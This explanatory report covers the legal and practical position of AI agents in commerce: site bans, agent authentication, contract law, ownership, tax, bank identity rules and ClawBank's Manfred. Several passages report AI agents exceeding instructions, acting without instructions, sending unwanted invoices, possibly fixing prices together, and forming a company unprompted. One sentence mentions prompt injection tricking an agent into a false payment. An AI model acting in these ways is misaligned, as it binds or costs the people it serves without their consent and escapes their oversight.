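Advertising is another reason to turn agents away. Amazon argued that it has to filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Cloudflare treats an advert as a sign that the owner wanted a person to see the page, Lee and Becker explain in *Your site, your rules*. From 15 September 2026, websites that newly join Cloudflare therefore block AI agents on pages with adverts unless the owner chooses otherwise. The same default blocks crawlers that collect training data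 for AI models, even if they also index pages for search, as Google's main crawler does. Crawlers that only do search are still allowed.

More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, though its new default affects only those joining now. The default applies to AI agents acting on a person's behalf, even with that person's permission. Forums and job boards that depend on advertising are also places where an AI agent might look for customers.

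Critics reply that such bans protect the companies that impose them. Perplexity said Amazon was "more interested in serving you ads" than in making shopping easier, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Amazon also has its own shopping tools, Rufus and Buy For Me. EMARKETER's *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents* says eBay's ban covers Amazon's tools but presumably not ChatGPT, because eBay had worked with OpenAI to test an AI agent. A single operator with one AI agent probably can't negotiate such an exception the way a large company can.

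The Ninth Circuit wrote that an injunction against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice", and it found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing. However, the judges were assessing Amazon's evidence against one product, and many other sites have good evidence of spam. Those sites can respond more easily by banning all AI agents than by vetting each one. The reason for exempting partners is less clear, since eBay may trust a company it has vetted, or it may want to decide who gets to compete with whom.

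### Signed traffic

An AI agent gains nothing by identifying itself to a website that bans all AI agents. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, would let websites recognise particular agents instead of guessing from IP addresses and browser details. The agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps one private and publishes the other at a web address. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the web address. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. It can then allow, limit or block all traffic signed under that address.

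A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, say it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An operator can also abandon an address with a bad reputation and set up a new one. Web Bot Auth is for honest operators who want sites to recognise their software from one visit to the next.

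It therefore wouldn't show Amazon who had approved a purchase. The identity-checking company Proof has proposed a different protocol, x401, to do that. As Daodu describes it, a website can demand proof of whom an AI agent represents, based on a government identity document and a biometric check, before accepting a transaction. This would help authorised AI agents, but an agent with no human behind it still couldn't pass the identity check.

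Signing web requests doesn't require identity documents, so an AI agent with nobody behind it could in principle do so honestly, but getting websites to act on the signature is harder. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* complains that operators have to apply to Cloudflare for recognised status and meet its policy and a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removes those whose traffic becomes inactive. An AI agent that repaired one checkout page a week would be unlikely to qualify.

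Acceptance is growing among large companies. In August 2025 Cloudflare's first group of signed agents included OpenAI's ChatGPT agent and Goose, from the payments company Block. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* lists Shopify, the web-hosting company Vercel and the card network Visa among the companies that have implemented Web Bot Auth. However, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force is still drafting it.

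Websites can also block AI agents that they recognize. Cloudflare used to let verified bots through by default. Lee and Becker write that since July 2026, verification only makes a bot eligible for access, and the site owner's setting for the bot's category determines whether it gets in. A properly signed AI agent can still be blocked on a page with adverts. Identifying itself can even make an AI agent easier to exclude. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. Ropes & Gray note that the label Perplexity then declined to add would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

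## Can an AI agent make a contract or own what it earns?

Suppose a marketplace does let an AI agent in, and the shop owner accepts its offer to repair the checkout page for $200. If the agent has an operator, this is an ordinary contract between the shop owner and the operator. The agent wrote the offer and will do the work, but it is not a party to the contract, just as a vending machine is not a party to the sale of a drink.

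If the AI agent isn't acting for a person or company, there is probably no contract. A contract needs at least two parties who can owe each other something, and here the shop owner is the only one. The shop owner has nobody to sue if the page stays broken, and nobody can sue for the $200 if the shop owner refuses to pay.

### The rules on contracts made by software

US law had rules for contracts made by software long before language models existed. In 1999 the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts laws for states to adopt, approved the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA). Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

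UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person reviewing each step. AI agents fit this definition. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human, as in the checkout repair. Minnesota Statutes' *Automated Transactions* section copies both rules word for word.

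These rules assume that each electronic agent belongs to somebody. UETA defines a transaction as taking place between two or more "persons", a term that covers individuals, companies, trusts, estates and "any other legal or commercial entity". The official comments describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who employs it, which weighs against arguing that an AI agent is itself a commercial entity. According to the comments, when no human is watching, the intention to make a contract "flows from the programing and use of the machine".

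The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 takes a similar approach to interstate and foreign commerce, so it also applies in New York. A court may not reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the person who would be bound. E-SIGN leaves it to other law to identify that person.

US agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be persons, so an AI agent does not have the legal status of an employee who buys supplies for a company. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) quotes the standard definition, in which one person (the principal) "manifests assent to another person" (the agent) that the agent will act for the principal. The agent must agree to this and owes the principal loyalty. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US case law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people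 who use them, because a program cannot hold rights or owe duties. An AI agent cannot be a principal for the same reason, so when Luna hired workers for Andon Market, their contracts had to be with Andon Labs.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law covers systems whose behaviour is not fully predictable. Article 5 protects a contract from being challenged solely because no human reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action by whatever procedure the parties have agreed. If they have agreed none, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

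That person may be hard to identify, since one company may supply the model, another may host the AI agent and a third may set its task. The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action, along with the nature of the contract and the customs of the trade. The person need not have known what the system was doing.

A model law has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL's overview of enactments, published on 1 September (UNCITRAL, 2026), has no column for this model law.

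### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Contract law often depends on what the parties knew. For example, a court may set a contract aside if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other knowingly took advantage of it. When two programs trade, their owners may not learn of the contract until afterwards. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

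Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell there, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. B2C2, a trading company, had its own program on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, one of B2C2's directors, had designed that program to keep working when the exchange had too few orders to calculate a price. It then used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

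In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its pricing program, which lost access to outside prices, and Quoine's orders stopped. Six days later the exchange's software calculated that two customers could no longer cover their ether loans, so it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

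Quoine argued that the two customers had traded by mistake and that nobody would have agreed to such a price face to face. Most of the judges refused to imagine a face-to-face meeting, because the traders had chosen to let programs deal for them. Their test was whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. The judges found that he was not, so the contracts stood and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by cancelling them.

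The majority counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned up to the moment of the contract. Otherwise a trader could discover that the other side's system had failed, leave the program running and keep the profit.

One of the judges, Jonathan Mance, disagreed. As *Algorithmic Contracts* summarises his dissent, a court could set a contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would find it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong, regardless of when the mistake arose.

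The majority's test is hard to apply to AI agents. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so its code was good evidence of what Boonen intended. An AI agent built on a language model may respond differently to the same message, and its operator may have written only a sentence or two of instructions.

Suppose the shop owner types $2,000 instead of $200, and before accepting, the AI agent writes in its reasoning log that this is probably a typing error. If a human employee had noticed, the law would generally treat the employer as knowing too. But if the AI agent is only a tool, it has no knowledge that the law can attribute to the operator, who may not have seen the mistake. The majority's test might then let the operator keep the extra $1,800. Mance's test gives a more sensible answer because it does not require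 anyone to have noticed the mistake.

### When the AI agent exceeds its instructions

If the operator told the AI agent never to accept less than $150 and it agrees to do the repair for $90, the operator almost certainly has to honour the deal. According to UETA's introduction, the actions of machines "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. Under the UNCITRAL model law, too, a surprising outcome alone is not a reason to deny that the action was the operator's. The shop owner can sue the operator if the repair never happens, and the operator can sue for the $90 if the shop owner doesn't pay.

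Agency law could be more lenient towards the operator. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a human agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. An agent without actual authority can still bind the principal if something the principal did leads the customer to reasonably believe the agent has authority. Under this rule, the operator would still be bound despite a secret $150 minimum, because the operator put the AI agent on the marketplace to make offers. But if a human agent hired to repair websites agreed to sell the principal's car, the buyer probably could not claim the car.

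The rule that a user is responsible for a tool has no equivalent limit, so the operator has to rely on other protections, such as the law of mistake. Article 8 of the UNCITRAL text gives countries the option of adding another protection. Under it, the customer cannot rely on an action that the operator could not reasonably have expected if the customer knew, or should have known, that the operator did not expect it. The customer probably could not rely on a promise to rebuild the shop's whole website for $1, but could rely on a promise to do a $90 repair.

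In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). That claim was about misleading information rather than the terms of a contract, but a court would probably be no more sympathetic to an operator who blamed an AI agent for an unfavourable contract.

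### When the operator is missing or gone

An operator who cannot be found is still a party to the contract. This favours the operator, who can come forward at any time and sue for the $200. The shop owner also has a claim but does not know whom to sue. US courts sometimes let people sue an unnamed defendant and then demand records from a marketplace or hosting company, but the legal costs would far exceed $200.

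The shop owner would be better off with a human intermediary. Under agency law, a person who makes a contract for someone they do not identify usually becomes a party to it as well, so the customer can sue the intermediary. An intermediary who falsely claims to have authority can also be liable. An AI agent cannot be sued in either case.

Anonymity can prevent a contract from forming. In an example from the comments to UETA, a visitor who enters a website without identifying herself or agreeing to anything creates no legal relationship. But if she clicks "I agree" to a clear condition, she is bound by it, and the site's owner can use any reasonable evidence to show who she was. An AI agent that accepts a written job offer is closer to the visitor who clicks "I agree".

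If the operator has died, the result depends on when the AI agent made the deal. A contract made before the death normally passes to the operator's estate, so the executor can collect the $200, and the shop owner can claim against the estate if the work is not done. Contracts that depend on the dead person's own skill are an exception, but the operator was not going to do this repair personally.

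An AI agent may also keep making deals after its operator dies, as long as someone pays for the server. Under the traditional rule, an offer lapses when the person who made it dies, and a dead person cannot make a new one. Under the Restatement, a human agent's actual authority ends only when the agent learns of the death, so a deal made before then can still bind the estate. Because software cannot legally know anything, it is not obvious how this rule would apply to an AI agent, even one that has processed a report of the death.

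An executor who discovers the AI agent and leaves it running has probably made the estate its user, and an estate is a person under UETA. If nobody knows about the agent, UNCITRAL's factors conflict, since nobody controls the agent but the estate benefits from its earnings, and a court could decide either way.

Dissolved companies raise a similar problem. A Delaware corporation continues to exist for three years after dissolution so that it can sue, be sued and settle its affairs, but it may not carry on its old business. The shop owner could therefore enforce a repair contract that the AI agent made before the dissolution. If the AI agent took the job five years after the dissolution, the shop owner would have to show that somebody else, such as a former director who kept paying for the server, was now the agent's user.

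### Who owns the money

Payment under a valid contract belongs to the party who earned it, so the operator owns the $200 whether it arrives in a bank account or in a crypto wallet that only the AI agent can open. The operator has more limited rights to sell in work made entirely by an AI agent, because US copyright law requires a human author. A customer who buys such code or pictures may be unable to stop others from copying them.

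Quoine had practical control of the bitcoin in B2C2's account because it ran the exchange's ledger, but it had no right to take the bitcoin back. The Singapore International Commercial Court first heard the case, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), and found that cryptocurrencies have the hallmarks of property and that Quoine had held B2C2's bitcoin on trust. The Court of Appeal rejected the finding of a trust and left open whether bitcoin can be held on trust at all.

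Under some US laws, only a person can have "control" of an electronic asset. Under Section 16 of UETA, which covers electronic versions of documents such as promissory notes, a person has control if a reliable system identifies them as the holder. Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a newer set of rules that many states have adopted for crypto tokens, also defines control by what a person can do. An AI agent with the only key to a wallet therefore lacks legal control of the tokens, even though nobody else can move them.

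Ownership is least clear if the shop owner pays $200 in stablecoins to an AI agent that has no operator. The shop owner could ask for the money back, arguing that it was paid under a contract that never existed. In Quoine's case, the judges rejected an unjust enrichment claim against B2C2 because the trades were valid contracts, which would not be true here. Whoever launched the AI agent might also claim the money, arguing that their funds and equipment produced it, but whoever won would still need the wallet's key to collect it.

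### Who owes the tax

US federal income tax applies to individuals, companies, estates and trusts, so the operator owes the tax on what an AI agent earns. If the operator runs the agent as a business, the costs are generally deductible. On the $200 repair, the taxable profit would be the $85 left after costs. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats cryptocurrency as property, so an operator paid in stablecoins reports their dollar value at the time they arrive.

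An operator cannot avoid the tax by letting the AI agent keep the money. In *Lucas v. Earl* (1930), the Supreme Court held that a man owed tax on his whole salary because he had earned it, even though he had contracted to give half of it to his wife. A wallet with a sealed key is a harder case, because the IRS has taxed some crypto rewards only once the taxpayer gained "dominion and control" over them, and the operator would never gain that control. But a court may have little sympathy for an operator who chose to lock the money away.

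If an AI agent has no operator, the tax authority has no one to tax, and this can create work for the agent's customers. A US business generally has to withhold 24% of a payment it must report to the IRS if the recipient supplies no tax number, and many businesses would rather hire someone else.

### Is someone always answerable?

UNCITRAL's model law assumes that existing contract law can handle AI agents with a few clarifications. On this view, software has no will of its own, and whoever chose to run it and hopes to profit from it should bear the risk of what it does. Article 10 adds that using an automated system is no excuse for breaking the law. Because operators bear the losses from bad deals, they also have a good reason to set limits on their AI agents.

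Blycha and colleagues think the law is much less prepared. They describe a "legal attribution gap", in which an AI agent may exceed its authority or act in ways that neither its principal nor its deployer could foresee. Security protocols can show which AI agent acted and whether it had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. AI agents from different companies might even cooperate unlawfully, for example by fixing prices. Courts would decide who is responsible slowly and long after the event. They propose a register that ties each AI agent to an identified legal person, with legal limits that software checks before the AI agent acts.

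Employers are often liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that it is hard to hold a founder liable in the same way for what the founder's AI agents do without oversight, because the agents are not employees.

Lack of foresight does not necessarily prevent a contract from binding someone. Customers on Quoine's exchange did not know that their trades were happening, but the trades still bound them. Blycha and colleagues argue that operators now have ample warning that AI agents exceed their instructions, so unpredictable behaviour is a foreseeable risk. That is a good reason to hold operators responsible under existing law.

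The stronger objection is that all these rules depend on the AI agent having a user. They work well when an agent uses its operator's accounts or runs a company's, because there is always an identifiable operator or company, but badly when it keeps trading from its own wallet after every person or company connected with it has died, dissolved or lost interest. A register would help a customer find an operator who was hiding, but it would not help much if the operator had died, unless somebody kept the entries up to date.

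## Why can an AI agent not open a bank account in its own name?

Under the US customer identification rule (31 CFR 1020.220), a bank's customer must be a person in the legal sense, which includes companies. Before opening an account, the bank must collect the customer's name, address, identification number and, for a human, date of birth. An AI agent could fill in every field, but it has no true answer for most of them.

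### Filling in the application

Suppose the AI agent that repaired the checkout page has no operator and tries to deposit its $200 in a bank. The bank's online application offers a choice between a personal and a business account. The regulations' definition of a "person" lists individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, estates and several other bodies, and ends with "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". The AI agent is none of these, so neither choice is right, but it picks the personal account.

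An AI agent can easily give a bank a name, but the name does little to identify it, because ten copies of the same agent could apply under ten different names or all under one.

A date of birth is harder for an agent to provide, because the day someone first started the software isn't a birth. The rule requires a date of birth only from individuals, so companies don't have to provide one.

An individual opening an account gives the street address of a home or business. Someone without one can give a military post office box or the street address of a relative or other contact. An AI agent could give the address of the data centre where it runs, but it has no home or business there, and the hosting company might move it to another building.

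The hardest requirement to meet is the identification number. A US applicant needs a taxpayer identification number, which for a human is usually a Social Security number. The government does not issue these to software. Companies get an employer identification number from the Internal Revenue Service, but the application must name a human "responsible party" with their own tax number, unless the applicant is a government body. A foreign applicant can use a passport or similar government document, but no government issues those to software either.

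The bank must then check the answers until it can reasonably believe it knows who the customer is. It may look at a driving licence or passport, or compare the details with a credit agency's records. Banks can largely choose how they check, but they still need a person whose identity they can check. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes the same obstacle across regulated finance, where an AI agent cannot simply enter a transaction because account opening, identity screening and decisions about liability come first.

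A more capable model still could not open an account in its own name without deception. If it used a forged passport, the bank would close the account after discovering the forgery, and any human who helped could face prosecution.

Even a bank that trusted an AI agent would have no lawful way to record it as the customer. That might change if a legislature made AI agents legal persons. The phrase about "legal personalities" is open-ended, so the definition could then cover them without amendment, although they would still need an address and a tax number.

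A human can open an account for the AI agent to use, but the human is then the bank's customer. Under the regulations, the same is true of an individual who opens an account for a civic club that is not a legal person, or a parent who opens one for a small child. Saul's $250 was in a bank account on the same basis, with Bottleneck Labs presumably as the customer.

### The humans behind a company

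If the AI agent applies for a business account in a company's name, section 1010.230 of the same regulations requires the bank to identify the company's beneficial owners, the humans who ultimately own or control it. They include every individual who owns 25% or more of the company, directly or indirectly, and one individual with significant responsibility for controlling or managing it.

A company with five equal owners has no owner with a 25% stake, but it must still name one individual who controls it, such as its chief executive. If an AI agent makes all of a company's decisions, the company cannot truthfully name anyone. The agent may be able to fill in the company's forms, but they must still include a human's name.

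The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that administers these rules, has relaxed several requirements since the start of 2025:

- In March 2025 it freed companies formed in the US from a separate duty to report their owners to FinCEN itself. Banks still have to ask.
- In June 2025 it and the banking regulators let banks get a customer's tax number from another source instead of from the customer.
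- In February 2026 it stopped requiring banks to identify a company's owners again every time the company opens another account.
- In October 2026 federal regulators confirmed that banks can check identity with government-issued digital credentials, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Clears Path for Digital IDs in Bank Customer Verification, With Caveats* (2026).

All four save work for banks or for customers who already have a legal identity. An AI agent has no tax number for a bank to look up and no government credential to show.

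Moving abroad would not help much, because more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow the anti-money-laundering standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body. The standards define a beneficial owner as the human who ultimately owns or controls a customer, or on whose behalf a transaction is made. If a bank can find no such owner of a company, it should identify the human who holds the senior management position. A country that accepted software in that role would risk being placed on the FATF's public lists of countries with weak controls, which make foreign banks wary of doing business there.

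The European Union's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from 10 July 2027, also defines beneficial owners as natural persons. It sets the ownership threshold at 25%, and the European Commission can lower it to 15% for riskier types of company. Banks will have to ask individuals for their place of birth and nationality as well as the details that US banks collect. If a company has no identifiable beneficial owner, the bank must record that fact and identify all its senior managers, who must also be human. The regulation also bans anonymous accounts.

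### What the rules are for

Congress ordered the customer identification rule in the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The rule is meant to let investigators trace money to someone they can question, prosecute or cut off from the financial system. FinCEN added the beneficial ownership rule in 2016 because criminals could hide their identities behind companies.

Nobody can fine or imprison an AI agent, even though its logs might give investigators a fuller record of a payment than most humans could. Closing its account would do little if another copy could apply for a new one the next day. A criminal could also use thousands of such accounts to move money with no human name on any of them.

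The penalties make banks cautious even in doubtful cases. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges over its weak controls against money laundering and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A regulator also capped the size of its US retail banking business. The charges mostly concerned a failure to monitor transactions, which a bank must keep doing after it has checked a customer's identity. Employees who deliberately break the rules can go to prison. A bank has little to gain by taking these risks for an AI agent, since earning 3% on the agent's $200 would bring in only $6 a year.

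### Banks also refuse AI agents that act for a customer

An operator can satisfy all these rules with her own passport, open an account and give her AI agent the password. In October 2026, several of the largest US banks were trying to stop this. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that banks had found outside AI agents using customers' accounts, generally with the customer's permission and login details. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so the customer's permission was not enough to authorize an agent's access.

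Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside AI agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it. This type of access, used by budgeting apps such as Quicken, lets software see an account but not act on it. An AI agent with read-only access could confirm that the $200 had arrived, but could not spend any of it on hosting.

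The banks' main difficulty is telling who is behind an action. One executive told Mills that the bank struggled to distinguish one AI agent from another, or tell whether a customer had given an agent access. Some AI agents had telephoned call centres or appeared to act without instructions. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) had reported in June that two industry leaders thought banks' fraud and identity controls were not built for software acting as the customer.

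Banks also worry about who pays for an AI agent's mistakes. Bank of America is keeping its restriction while it works out who is liable for payments that an agent authorises, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account (Albu, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, 2026). Customers may have little protection. A transaction does not count as unauthorised if the customer shared the login, according to a source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

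It isn't clear how much harm AI agents have done so far. Mills relied heavily on unnamed sources, and Morgan Stanley said it had not observed rogue AI agents on its platforms. Richard Wurster, chief executive of Charles Schwab, gets a daily count of the AI agents his brokerage has blocked, and Dunya News quotes him as saying "it's not many". JPMorgan's warning about thousands of rogue agents was mostly about what could happen. Still, a bank can act before losses are large, and the Qwen agent sent its unwanted invoices through a working payment account.

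Customers can argue that the money is theirs and that they chose the AI agent. Banks already let someone else, such as a bookkeeper or a relative with a power of attorney, act on a customer's account. Federal law also gives consumers a right to their account information and defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for them. However, that right does not cover payments, and an AI agent may not count as a representative.

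Banks also have a financial reason to keep AI agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash every night to wherever it earned the most. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, in which US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, compared with 3.3% to 5% elsewhere. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

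That figure is best read as an upper limit, since it assumes the banks would have to pay 3% on every dollar. But even a fraction of it would be a strong incentive. The economist also warned of wider harm, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, which suggests they think the restrictions do more than protect the banks' profits.

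Under Wells Fargo terms that took effect on 24 November 2026, customers who let an AI agent into their accounts are responsible for what it does, even when it makes a mistake. In *Bankerna*, a Swedish report on the change, Colliander (2026) notes that several large US banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. California is now examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses caused by AI agents to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

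An operator can also change banks. Yang's *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* describes smaller banks that give AI agents access while JPMorgan and others restrict it. The big banks could change their policies without any change in the law, and some expect to. Several executives told Mills that customers will want to use AI agents and that banks need to find a middle ground. JPMorgan is keeping outside AI agents out until it has finished building tools to protect its customers. More reliable models would help agents get access to accounts, but they would not change who can be the customer.

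### Know your agent

One possible middle ground is "know your agent", a set of proposed checks on which AI agent is acting, for whom and with what authority. At a business conference in Macau in September, Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, part of the Chinese payments company Ant Group, reduced it to three questions: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" (Gordon, 2026, *Know your agent*).

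Gong breaks the idea into five checks. The table applies them to the AI agent that repairs websites, first with an operator who lets it spend $50 a day on hosting, and then with no operator.

| Check | What the bank would ask | With an operator | With no operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who runs the AI agent, and which legal person stands behind it? | The operator, who is already a customer | Nobody |
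| Capability | What can it do, and with which model and tools? | Repair websites and buy hosting | The same |
| Authority | What may it do, and up to what limit? | Spend $50 a day on hosting | No customer has authorised anything |
| Provenance | What instruction and steps led to this payment? | The operator's instruction and a log | A log, but no customer's instruction |
| Recourse | Who can stop it or put a mistake right? | The operator | Nobody |

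The AI agent without an operator passes only the capability check. Gong stresses that being able to do something differs from having permission to do it, and that the legal person remains responsible throughout. "Know your agent" therefore identifies a delegate rather than creating a new kind of customer, much as a bank might check a bookkeeper's authority to use a company's account.

These checks could fill a gap in the existing rules on delegates. The FATF expects a bank to identify any person who claims to act for a customer and to confirm that the customer authorised them. An AI agent is not a person, so it is unclear how a bank should apply that standard to it.

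Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, describes how an AI agent would carry a digital credential (Daly, 2026, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*). The operator would first store a verified digital version of her passport or driving licence. Her agent could then show the bank a signed record of what she had authorised it to do and within what limits. The bank would check this record before each payment, so it would allow a $40 hosting bill but block a $500 one that exceeded her limit. Shikiar thinks banks are right to limit AI agents until such credentials exist.

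The FIDO Alliance is working on identity with the International Organization for Standardization, the OpenID Foundation and the World Wide Web Consortium. Many customers do not yet have a digital identity to build on. People in Sweden and Norway have had one for years, and EU countries must offer one by the end of 2026, though the European Commission doubts that all of them will meet the deadline. The US government has left digital identity to the states. Daly lists six that offer digital driving licences, and Shikiar says most people do not know what to do with them.

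Payment companies are also trying to agree on which AI agents to trust. On 6 September 2026 Ant International, Mastercard and Visa announced that they would develop a shared framework so that a card network, a digital wallet and a marketplace could all recognise the same agent. They are working through a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. Public registries of AI agents already exist on the Ethereum blockchain, but research that Gong cites found that many of the entries were placeholders with no active agent. Gong also finds no common format yet for the evidence that should accompany a payment.

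Regulators have given little public guidance. The US Federal Reserve declined to comment on its contacts with the banks, but Albu reports that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise an AI agent and who is liable if something goes wrong. In Britain, the banking trade body UK Finance has asked for clearer rules on digital verification (Liang, 2026, *UK Finance prepares for AI agents, wants clarity on digital verification*). In an April note quoted by Gordon, the International Monetary Fund pointed out that payment systems depend on predictable rules and clear accountability, while an AI agent may respond differently to the same prompt.

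A valid credential would not show that the AI agent's decision was sensible. Prompt injection could still trick a properly authorised AI agent into paying a false hosting bill for less than $50. Gong proposes matching human approval to the risk. A small payment to an approved supplier could go through automatically, while a new payee or an unusual amount would need human confirmation. The checks would also have to continue after the first day, because a model update can change how the AI agent behaves even if its spending limit stays the same.

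## Can a company or a hired person stand in for the agent?

A company can be a bank's customer even where an AI agent cannot, and it can let the agent run its affairs. Because the company is a legal person, if the agent repairs the checkout page on its behalf, the company is the party to the contract and owns the $200. The agent gains no rights of its own, but it can use the company's rights while it runs the company.

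The usual choice in the US is a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, are generally not liable for its debts. Software can fill in all the forms to create one, but it is less clear whether a human has to be named on them.

### Manfred's company

The best-known attempt is Manfred, an AI agent built by ClawBank, which provides financial services for AI agents. According to JBizNews, ClawBank announced on 1 May 2026 that Manfred had formed a company without being directly instructed to, and cited the registration of Aineko LLC in Ohio. Manfred also had an employer identification number from the IRS, an insured bank account and a crypto wallet. In *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, Griffin (2026) quotes ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, as saying that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before.

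BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026) says that no human signed the founding documents or typed anything into the IRS website. Each step has a legal requirement that software cannot meet, though software may well have done all the typing.

The first step was to register the company under *Section 1706.16* of the Ohio Revised Code, which requires "one or more persons" to execute the articles of organisation, the document that creates an LLC. The definition of a person in *Section 1706.01* covers individuals, companies, trusts, estates, governments and similar bodies, but not software. The articles must also name a statutory agent, who receives legal papers for the company and must sign to accept the role. An electronic signature counts if someone intends it to authenticate the document. Manfred could therefore have added a signature for Conder, but could not have signed for itself.

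The requirement for a human is most explicit for the company's tax number. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require a company to name a human "responsible party", defined as the person who ultimately owns or controls it and has enough power over its money to decide, in practice, where it goes. The responsible party must be human even if they are a foreigner who is not eligible for a US tax number of their own, in which case they can write "foreign" in its place.

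So either Manfred's application named a human or it was false. Conder is the obvious candidate, since he built ClawBank through a company in Kent, Ohio, but the published accounts do not identify the person named on the form. BlockEden.xyz describes the same two possibilities and calls ClawBank's statement that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required" "studiously ambiguous".

BlockEden.xyz also reports that the number arrived within seconds. That suggests an automated system accepted a complete form, not that the IRS decided an AI agent can found a company. BlockEden.xyz predicts that companies formed by AI agents could go from one to a thousand within a year. The IRS issues only one number per responsible party per day, so one human acting as the responsible party would need almost three years to get numbers for a thousand companies.

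The bank's identity rules would again have required a human who controls the company. Some banks ask for more than the legal minimum. Chase's *You can open your LLC account online*, for example, requests the date of birth and tax number of everyone who owns at least 10% of the business. Deposit insurance protects the account holder's money if the bank fails, whoever operates the account, so it has no bearing on Manfred's legal status.

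Before Aineko LLC was registered, Manfred had already claimed in a published manifesto to have a bank account, JBizNews reports. If that was true, the account must at first have belonged to someone other than the company.

BlockEden.xyz makes two weak legal points. It says Manfred's company may have trouble with the federal duty to report beneficial owners, but that duty no longer applied to companies formed in the US. It also calls Manfred "a tax-resident entity". By default, the IRS ignores a single-member LLC for income tax, and the member reports its income on their own return. If Aineko LLC has one human member and has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, Manfred's profits are that person's income.

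There may not be any profits. Conder told reporters that Manfred might start trading cryptocurrency by the end of May, but ClawBank does not appear to have published any figures for its earnings since.

In July, ClawBank and the company Shodai announced that two incorporated AI agents had negotiated and signed a contract for a logo. It was a Ricardian contract, written both as legal prose and as code that a computer can carry out. According to Unchained's *ClawBank and Shodai say two AI agents have signed the first Ricardian contract*, Conder had given the agents "one goal: find another legal entity, and buy or sell something". ClawBank's AI agents seem to have been on both sides of the deal, so the deal is not evidence that either agent can attract a paying customer.

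### Meow's service

Meow, which provided Saul's account through Grasshopper Bank, sells much of what ClawBank described but is clearer about who owns the result.

Meow first let AI agents apply for accounts in April 2026. An investor in the company tried it and described the process in Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026). He typed one prompt, and his AI agent read Meow's instructions and worked through the application until it reached the verification documents, which a human had to approve. He wrote that the legal account holder is still the human or the verified company, because US banking law requires it. This admission is more credible because he has a financial interest in making the product sound impressive.

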